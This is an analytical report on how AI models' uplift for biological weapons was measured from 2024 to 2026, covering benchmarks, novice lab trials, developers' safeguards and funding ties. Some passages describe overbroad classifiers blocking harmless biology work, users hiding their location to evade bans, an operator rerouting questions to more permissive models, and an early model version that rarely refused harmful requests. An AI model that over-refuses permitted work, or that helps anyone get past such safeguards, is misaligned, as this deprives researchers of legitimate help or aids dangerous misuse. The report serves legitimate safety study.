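In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) agreed with OpenAI on this question. They recommended a significance threshold of 0.05 and at least 95 percent power, and warned that strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". They also recommended publishing both the corrected and uncorrected p-values. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials of AI recommend nearly the opposite, a threshold of 0.005 for new claims.

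The two recommendations would require studies of nearly the same size. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown. With two-sided tests, that takes about 170 to 300 people per group at a threshold of 0.005 and the usual 80 percent power, or about 160 to 290 at a threshold of 0.05 and 95 percent power. An experiment with OpenAI's four groups would have needed more than 600 people. The choice of threshold matters most when a study is too small, as this one was.

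Vaccaro and colleagues also wanted researchers to stop treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. They proposed equivalence testing, in which a researcher decides how large an uplift would matter and then has to show that the true effect is smaller. If OpenAI had set that limit at 1 point, its expert result would have failed the test, because the interval extends well past 1. Even a measured uplift of 0.2 points would have failed with groups of 25. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety, but someone has to choose the limit.

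### How large an uplift should cause alarm

Nobody knew what that limit should be, and OpenAI listed this as one of the main unsolved problems. As a rough attempt, it counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. On nearly every task, more people with GPT-4 reached that score than people without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Marcus found these counts more worrying than the averages. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 points, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and he noted that this could be read as GPT-4 making success four times more likely. But OpenAI reserved a score of 10 for a fully successful answer, so 8 points marked a level of concern rather than success. The numbers are also small. If the five high scorers had been split between the groups at random, at least four would have ended up in the GPT-4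 group about 17 percent of the time.

Marcus also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results were not independent. If random assignment had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to lead on every task.

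His more general argument does not depend on these calculations. A single expert who succeeds could cause a catastrophe, so a small rise in the number of very good answers may matter more than a change in the average score. That is a good reason to report high scores separately, but it does not justify setting the threshold at 8 points. A study with 25 people per group will also contain too few high scorers to measure rare successes well.

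Vaccaro and colleagues later proposed a different measure, the score with AI divided by the score without it. This ratio is 1.15 for OpenAI's study and 0.94 for RAND's. It is easy to explain, but it does not suit a scale that starts at 1. A gain of 0.88 points gives a ratio of 1.44 if the control group scored 2 and 1.15 if it scored 6. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern, but no group that already averages more than 2 out of 10 could improve that much.

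Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a rule in advance for a study of 527 people at Amazon. An uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10 percent of the scale's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. OpenAI's scale runs from 1 to 10, so the size threshold would be 0.9 points, and the experts' gain in accuracy of 0.88 points would have fallen just short.

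Fixing the rule beforehand stops a developer from changing it after seeing the scores. But nobody has measured how a gain of 0.9 points in a written test changes the chance of a real attack, so the 10 percent figure is still a judgment. The level of information that counts as dangerous may also change over time. OpenAI expected it to depend on how easily people could turn the information into a physical weapon, for example through commercial laboratories that run experiments by remote control. If such services became more common, an uplift that was harmless in 2024 could become dangerous even if the model and the score stayed the same.

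## From written plans to laboratory trials and safety thresholds, 2024 to 2026

RAND and OpenAI scored written answers, so neither could show whether a better answer would help anyone in a laboratory. Over the next two years, researchers tested models on harder written questions and gave chatbots to novices doing laboratory work. The written tests showed large gains, but the biggest laboratory trial found no significant benefit. Developers had to choose their safeguards before anyone had explained the difference. By 2026, Anthropic was also judging whether individual scientists' projects were dangerous.

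### Models that outscored virologists

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. The test measures knowledge of what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which is close to the Frontier Model Forum's definition of tacit knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and more than half of its questions need an image.

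Each question lists several statements, usually four to ten, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except an LLM or a colleague. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts got 22 percent of the questions right and that the leading model of the time outscored 94 percent of the experts.

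A score of 22 percent looks poor for a specialist, but the marking is strict, because one wrong statement loses the whole question. If a person is equally likely to be right about each statement, and the statements are independent:

**Chance of a correct answer = (chance of judging one statement correctly)^(number of statements)**

When a question has six statements, someone who judges 78 percent of statements correctly will get about 22 percent of the questions right, compared with less than 2 percent for someone who guesses.

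SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has the same format but covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Experts score 31 percent on it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models from 2025 averaged 41 percent without human help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's score in November 2026 as 61 percent, the highest of 13 models.

These scores are good evidence that models contain a great deal of practical knowledge of virology, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do with a model, because the questions already describe the problem in a specialist's terms and list the possible answers.

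### Novices with a chatbot, on paper

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested whether novices could access this knowledge. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, including those from the VCT and HPCT. They alternated between using the internet alone and using it with several LLMs. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one each.

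The novices' VCT score rose from 5 percent with the internet to 28 percent with LLMs, and their HPCT score rose from 10 to 41 percent. Both scores with LLMs were higher than the experts'. The paper's headline figure, that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate" across all the tests, is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase.

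The strict marking also makes the gain look bigger than it would on another scale, so a reader who saw only "four times" might overestimate it. With six statements per question, a rise from 5 to 28 percent corresponds to judging 81 percent of individual statements correctly instead of 61 percent. That is still a substantial improvement, and the novices with LLMs also did better on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers.

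The comparison with experts is less reliable. The experts had at most half an hour per question, whereas the novices had what the paper calls ample time. The written results also come from only ten people, too few to represent novices in general, although differences in ability matter less than they did in RAND's experiment because each person worked under both conditions.

LLMs gave novices no advantage on one long virology problem. Those with LLMs scored 53 percent, and those without scored 58 percent. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the models' value lies in finding the right source. This fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. The evidence is thin, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

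Zhang and colleagues were alarmed that 89.6 percent of the participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and concluded that existing safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. But these participants may never have asked for anything a model would refuse, and the VCT deliberately excludes the most hazardous questions. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle an openly dangerous request.

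Anthropic's trials were closer to RAND's, because participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that they had up to two days and used either basic internet resources alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors, meaning errors that would make the plan fail.

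This result differed markedly from RAND's two years earlier. Part of the change surely came from better models, but RAND's chatbots had also kept their safeguards, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the improvement in the models. The number of participants is also a concern. Zhang and colleagues described the samples in earlier uplift studies as extremely small, citing 8 to 10 people as an example.

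### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hands-on trials started small. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, mainly because everyone did surprisingly well. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began a similar project in July 2024, using GPT-4o to help people with standard tasks such as growing cells.

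The first large trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

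The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They had a goal for each task, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included materials they did not need, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

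Very few participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three in advance as their main outcome.

| Outcome | Internet only | With LLMs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
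| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The trial's main result did not show uplift, but this is not strong evidence that there was none. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

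Cell culture showed the strongest sign of an effect. People with LLMs succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them succeeded. The last row of the table needs some caution because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Cell culture was also one of several secondary outcomes, so a p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it would be if cell culture were the only outcome tested.

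Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is best read as a guide for the next trial.

They also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM group than of the other group had reached the step. This is informative because someone who gets further may eventually finish. But the 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has normally passed the earlier ones.

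Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs came to think the models had helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Both trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the users are a better explanation for the different results than the models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 49 percent on a test of molecular biology. Novices with help from models scored 25 percent, about half as much, even though the test involved no laboratory work. Some novices overruled correct answers or could not tell which of two models to believe.

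The same thing probably happened at Active Site, where the users also had to carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem. Yet the people who used LLMs most, or who sent the most images, did no better at cell culture than the others, so more practice with chatbots might help less than expected.

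The models also made mistakes that a multiple-choice test would not have exposed. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with LLMs placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things.

The trial by Hong and colleagues offers a lot of support for the view that practical skill is the main barrier to biological weapons. Of the 77 novices given models that had outscored virologists on written tests, 73 failed to complete a simplified version of the work. They failed even though the trial removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

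But some of the trial's evidence fits that view poorly. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices with only the internet taught themselves to grow cells. Anthropic similarly concluded from its eight-person pilot that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people have suggested. It seems to be a serious obstacle in some tasks and a minor one in others, and the experts consulted before the Active Site trial were not good at predicting which.

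Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge are flawed and could create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb. They base their claim that models can already guide a motivated user on conversations with three models from 2024, all of which they judged to give accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

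The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult practical work, but it concerns chemistry, and a single success is little evidence of how many others tried and gave up. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models have the same weakness as Gryphon's tests in 2023. The two men knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. The Active Site trial used newer models and came closer to testing their claim, and most of its novices did not get far. In Brent and McKelvey's favour, those novices were paid volunteers who had eight weeks, whereas a fanatic might spend years.

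Active Site's result is the better guide to what an ordinary beginner could have done with a chatbot in the summer of 2025. It is much less informative about skilled users or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers acted before the laboratory results were available. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had said that AI's real-world effect on biological weapons was unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the key evidence secret. It added that rapid progress on tests was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models".

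In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its own safety policy. Anthropic wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give people with basic scientific training real help in making biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous. The planning trial contributed to the decision. The new protections included classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content.

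OpenAI made a similar choice that year for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and run code. Under OpenAI's policy, as preserved by the tracking site ConductAtlas, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High and activated the matching safeguards. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

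Both decisions reversed the burden of proof that OpenAI had used in January 2024, when a result had to be statistically significant to count as a warning. The Active Site estimate, with its range from 0.74 to 2.62, shows how much this matters. Under a rule that requires proof of uplift, the models pass, because the range includes 1, which means no effect. Under the equivalence testing that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed, with the limit set at a doubling, they fail, because the range also includes 2. If the limit were a tripling, they would pass again. (Neither company has said that it uses limits like these.)

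Equivalence testing also gives developers a reason to run large trials, because a small trial will seldom provide enough evidence for them to omit the safeguards. But a company may add restrictions because its evidence is poor, and these burden legitimate researchers.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers that covered a wide range of biology and blocked a lot of harmless work. In August 2026, the company cut the number of blocks by about 85 percent but continued to bar dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A cut that large suggests that the original settings were far too broad, at least for users outside those subjects.

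Governments also had some part in the testing. Anthropic said it had benefited from pre-release tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and pointed out that governments know more than companies about what hostile groups are planning. The UK institute also built the software that Zhang and colleagues used to question the models.

### From novices to experts in the 2026 system cards

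By 2026 the companies were asking the harder question of whether a model could help people who already had training and money. Anthropic divides the risk into two levels, CB-1 for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It had revised its threshold for new weapons between the two cards, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so the June and September findings may not rest on quite the same test. A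 company can have good reasons to revise its own threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to trust a change made just as the company's models approach that threshold.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Access therefore depends partly on who the user is, which the older classifiers could not take into account.

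OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both are rated High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI had assigned ChatGPT agent the same level more than a year earlier, which shows how wide the category is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for High and for the level above it, Critical.

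Some newer tests have little to do with novices. Turner (2026) highlights three in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In the first, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments supplied by seven academics. In the second, it had to invent new methods in computational biology. In the third, the research group Sequitur had the model run a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

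Using unpublished experiments is a good way to make sure that a model has not simply read the answers, but 21 is a small sample. If each experiment supplied one yes-or-no prediction, someone tossing a coin would get at least two-thirds of them right about 9 percent of the time. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, which seems right.

Models can also run specialised design software, which used to require an expert. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents for RAND and found that they could choose such tools and start using them. The team thought this could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. It had not yet tested whether the agents could design anything that works, and recommended doing so.

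SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused a set of harmful requests that earlier models had usually refused. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the classifiers had failed. Even so, finding this kind of weakness is a good argument for having outsiders test a model before release.

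SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared six months after it ended. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all moved on to newer models. On that timetable, a company can't use a laboratory trial to decide whether to release a particular model. It has to rely on benchmarks and automated tests, and use the occasional human trial to judge how far to trust those results.

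### Five research projects that Anthropic investigated

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, based on what people had done with its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five projects that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

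| Research | Claude's part | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked help with the grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing | Restricted the researcher to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
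| Venom molecules as possible painkillers, with some that could paralyse | Helped build a database and a design tool | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesign of toxins under a state research programme | Helped with the research and its progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Each of these projects has a plausible civilian purpose. The orthopoxvirus application proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus, a normal step towards a vaccine, but knowing what the gene does could also help someone preserve or strengthen its effect. The bird flu project resembles the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments that divided NSABB in 2012.

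Anthropic therefore looked at the circumstances as well as the science. In the chikungunya case, the applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in official reports. All five projects came from people who hid their location or identity to get around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

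These signs are suggestive, but most have innocent explanations. Scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. A researcher might also keep a report vague to protect an unpublished result. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

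Anthropic banned the accounts, and the location rule made this easier. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they were in an unsupported region, so it did not need to prove anything about weapons. If a university in the United States had submitted the same work, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the science was acceptable.

Some press coverage was less careful. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the five cases as models "being used to develop biological weapons", which went beyond what Anthropic had established. It also quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

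Anthropic also used "uplift" more loosely than the trials had, to mean how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. It judged the uplift in the bird flu case to be limited because the researcher had only weaker models and used them mainly for clerical help and planning. That is a reasonable reading of thousands of messages, but there was no comparison group and no measurement, so nobody knows what the researcher would have done with a search engine and a competent assistant.

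The evidence from the trials applies poorly to the five cases because nearly all of it concerned novices. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and they let the venom and toxin projects through because those were skilled work on new compounds. A trial in which novices try to grow cells provides almost no evidence of how much a virologist gains from a model that drafts a grant application in an hour.

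This makes Anthropic a reviewer of dual-use research, a job that US policy has given to institutions and funding agencies. In some ways the company is better placed than a university committee. It can see what researchers ask for, including the instruction to be vague, so it does not depend on what they choose to report. It can also see work in countries where US rules do not apply.

In other ways Anthropic is worse placed. It sees a conversation, which often covers only part of a project, and it can't inspect the laboratory or easily question the scientist the way NSABB questioned Fouchier. The company's report describes no outside panel and no way for a banned researcher to contest the decision. Because the details are secret, nobody else can check whether the company's suspicions were sound.

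Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to verified users, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. This would also suit its business, since it already runs such a programme. The cases support its argument, but they also show how hard the rule would be to enforce. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya case in May, the operator returned within days, having changed its service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

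## People, contracts and funding that linked the fields

In early 2023, Anthropic needed outside specialists to judge what information an attacker could get from its model. Casagrande told senators that the company approached Gryphon, a consultancy, which assigned people with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology to the work. RAND and OpenAI later used Gryphon too. By 2026, Anthropic was judging other people's biology projects.

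Contracts like these were the main link between biosecurity and AI when researchers designed the first studies. Career moves into AI testing became more important from 2024, and some specialists took part only as advisers. People disagree more about the role of funding, because one philanthropic funder supported biosecurity groups, AI safety groups and RAND.

### Rocco Casagrande and Gryphon's clients

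Casagrande is a biochemist who began his public career as a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq before the 2003 war. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, he led the UN's biological analysis laboratories there. He later founded Gryphon and led its gain-of-function study for NIH. He never joined an AI company, but AI developers became clients of Gryphon, as federal agencies already had.

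Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* includes a 2022 draft of six yes-or-no questions for estimating how much a research project could benefit public health. The questions were a useful next step because Gryphon's gain-of-function study had left benefits without a common scale, but the project stalled because the firm needed more money to put them to experts. Casagrande had also been asking for federal spending on laboratory safety, and in a 2019 paper for CSIS he estimated that the most important research would cost $10 million a year.

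The AI work moved much faster. Within ten months of starting, Gryphon had questioned models, helped run a controlled experiment and begun writing tests that several developers could reuse. Demand from developers clearly affected what these specialists worked on, regardless of what the specialists considered most urgent.

The contracts gave Gryphon conflicting incentives. It had a reason not to embarrass a client that might hire it again, but as a seller of safety tests, it also stood to gain if the danger looked serious enough to need more of them. These incentives may not cancel out. Casagrande told the senators who his clients were, but neither his statement nor OpenAI's account of its study gives the value of the contracts.

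On 29 April 2024, three months after OpenAI published that study, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join its consulting business. Deloitte presented the purchase mainly as a way to serve federal health agencies, with AI safety as one of several attractions. The team also joined a group that audits companies, and accounting rules limit what such a group may sell to its audit clients.

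Casagrande moved to Deloitte too. His speaker page for the January 2026 CES technology show lists him as the firm's managing director for health security and mentions his work on the safety of AI models and biological design tools.

His colleagues are harder to trace. OpenAI's paper lists 13 authors and acknowledges another 34 people, but it does not give their employers or name the Gryphon virologist who graded the answers. One author, Shawn Jackson, may be the Jackson who was lead author of Gryphon's 2019 study of how laboratory techniques spread, but a shared surname isn't enough to establish that. Deloitte took on Gryphon's team as a whole, so many of its specialists probably moved there instead of to an AI company.

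### Biologists who moved into AI testing

SecureBio, on whose virology test models had outscored experts, followed a similar path to Gryphon's. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, SecureBio (2024) described itself as a biosecurity research non-profit affiliated with Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT. Its AI programme also began with a request from outside. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists* (2026), written with Donoughe, SecureBio's Ben Mueller recalled that AI companies had wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology.

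Mueller also credited the industry's Frontier Model Forum with "generous support" for the virology test. Industry support can bias a test, but this one produced bad publicity about the safety of the industry's products. By supporting written tests, companies may also subtly shift research toward them and away from laboratory trials.

Jasper Götting is the clearest example of someone who changed fields. He completed a doctorate in virology at Hannover Medical School and then worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to help lead the virology test and became head of the AI group in 2026.

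Seth Donoughe, his predecessor, came from outside biosecurity, after 16 years as a research biologist studying evolution and cells. Mueller first met him in February 2024. Neither man's arrival can explain the design of the first studies, because RAND and OpenAI had published theirs in January.

Donoughe also disagrees with some older biosecurity scholars about tacit knowledge. He reports that scientists, when studied carefully, tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and he concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. Ouagrham-Gormley had reached nearly the opposite view from studying the history of whole weapons programmes, whereas SecureBio mostly measures how individual experts do on hard problems. Donoughe's evidence is therefore a better guide to what a model can explain than to whether a group could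 act on the explanation.

In 2026 Donoughe moved from SecureBio to RAND, where he planned to work on preparing for disruption from AI, but he remained a senior adviser to SecureBio. By then a biologist could make a career of moving between organisations that test AI, which was hardly possible when Anthropic first contacted Gryphon.

The companies were also hiring specialists directly. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, found two advertisements that January. Anthropic wanted a policy manager with expertise in chemical weapons or explosives, at $245,000 to $285,000 a year. OpenAI offered more than $460,000, plus shares, for someone to lead its research on chemical and biological risk. Mueller praised SecureBio's scientists for resisting the high pay at such firms.

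Konrad cautioned that the advertisements weren't a complete change, because AI companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts. Still, hiring specialists changes who controls their work. Employees can examine a model earlier and more often than outside testers, but have more reason to fear for their jobs if they publish an unwelcome result.

### Advice to Congress and the White House

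Other specialists influenced AI policy as advisers. Inglesby, who had worked on Dark Winter and on the risk of laboratory accidents, advised a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. He wanted the health department to be able to require all buyers of synthetic DNA to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. He also asked for a rapid assessment of whether President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the week before, adequately addressed the most serious biological risks.

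DNA screening could stop an attacker whether they learned a method from a journal or an LLM. Inglesby could therefore recommend it before anyone had measured how much LLMs help attackers.

Casagrande advised the government while AI companies were paying his firm. When he briefed officials at the White House in April 2023, he had direct experience with the models, but his evidence came from a client's private system that the officials could not easily check.

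Some influence came through published work rather than personal contact. Both Mouton and colleagues and OpenAI cited a 2023 article by Jonas Sandbrink on how AI could assist the misuse of biology. To justify studying such an alarming subject, Mouton and colleagues also cited Herman Kahn's writing on the importance of studying nuclear war. Kahn had been a strategist at RAND, the institute that produced their study.

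### Open Philanthropy's grants

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and many prioritize preventing pandemics and AI-caused disasters. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder with close ties to the movement. Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Open Philanthropy was funding biosecurity before the chatbot tests began. According to the NTI staff biography *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants there, then became a vice president at NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The grants paid for new programmes at think tanks, leadership training, and work in China and India. NTI writes that they "rebuilt the field", which is a generous description from a staff biography.

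The same funder supported AI safety research, the effective altruism movement and RAND. The following grants appear on the funder's website or in a 2024 letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND's president, Jason Matheny.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, April 2023 | About $5.5 million | Technology fellowships and research |
| RAND, October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
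| RAND, 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| FAR AI | $2.4 million | Research on AI alignment |
| Effective Ventures Foundation | $23.2 million | Support for the Centre for Effective Altruism |

The April 2023 figure of $5.5 million is an inference. It is the $16 million total that Cruz reported for that year minus the October gift, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* lists as $10.5 million.

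Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both the October gift and the later $2.5 million, which weakens the claim that the funder chose RAND's projects. But a donor can still influence research by giving more money to a leader whose priorities it knows, and Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research arm), at a technology policy centre and in the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, recommended both gifts, and the funder listed them under risks from advanced AI rather than biosecurity.

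It is less clear whether any of this money paid for the chatbot experiment. RAND ran it in the summer of 2023, before the October gift, so only the April money could have arrived in time. A fund for research on emerging technology could easily cover such a study, but the stated purposes do not mention it.

### The dispute over RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, which it described as tied to tech billionaires, had played a key role in Biden's order. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the story in his September 2024 letter to Matheny. According to Cruz's summary, Politico found that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety and security. Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden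 signed the order.

A RAND spokesperson replied that the institute had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a recommendation can be a long draft. Neither account shows how much of RAND's wording survived, or whether officials had already decided what they wanted before they asked RAND.

Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Cruz offered these as further evidence, saying that all six appeared in the order six weeks later. This fits Politico's account, but officials may have heard the same proposals from others, and RAND may have known what the White House was already planning. Together with RAND's acknowledged help on the drafting, the match is fairly good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but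 it is not evidence that a donor asked RAND to do so.

The letter also lists personal ties between RAND and the AI companies. Matheny was one of the five members of a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Cruz wrote in September 2024 as though Matheny were still on the trust, but cited only an announcement from a year earlier. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND whom Cruz called an advocate of effective altruism, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

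RAND did not name the two models it tested in the chatbot experiment, so outsiders cannot tell whether one came from a company that Matheny, RAND's president, was helping to oversee through his seat. That company would have benefited from a reassuring result. Publishing the names would have let readers judge the conflict of interest, which is a stronger reason for doing so than those Walsh gave.

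Other parts of the letter are much weaker. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although it is a separate grant-maker. He also treated the order's safety section as a plan to control speech, although its reporting rules concerned safety tests of powerful models. Mouton and colleagues presented their experiment as serving the order's aims. RAND had therefore advised on the policy and then offered research in support of it. This is common for a think tank, but it makes RAND less independent in judging the policy.

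Cruz sent similar complaints to federal agencies that had borrowed AI staff from outside organisations, arguing that these staff might be serving their funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* covered those letters but cautioned that officials' ties to a think tank do not show that its donors dictated the officials' opinions.

### Who chose the question

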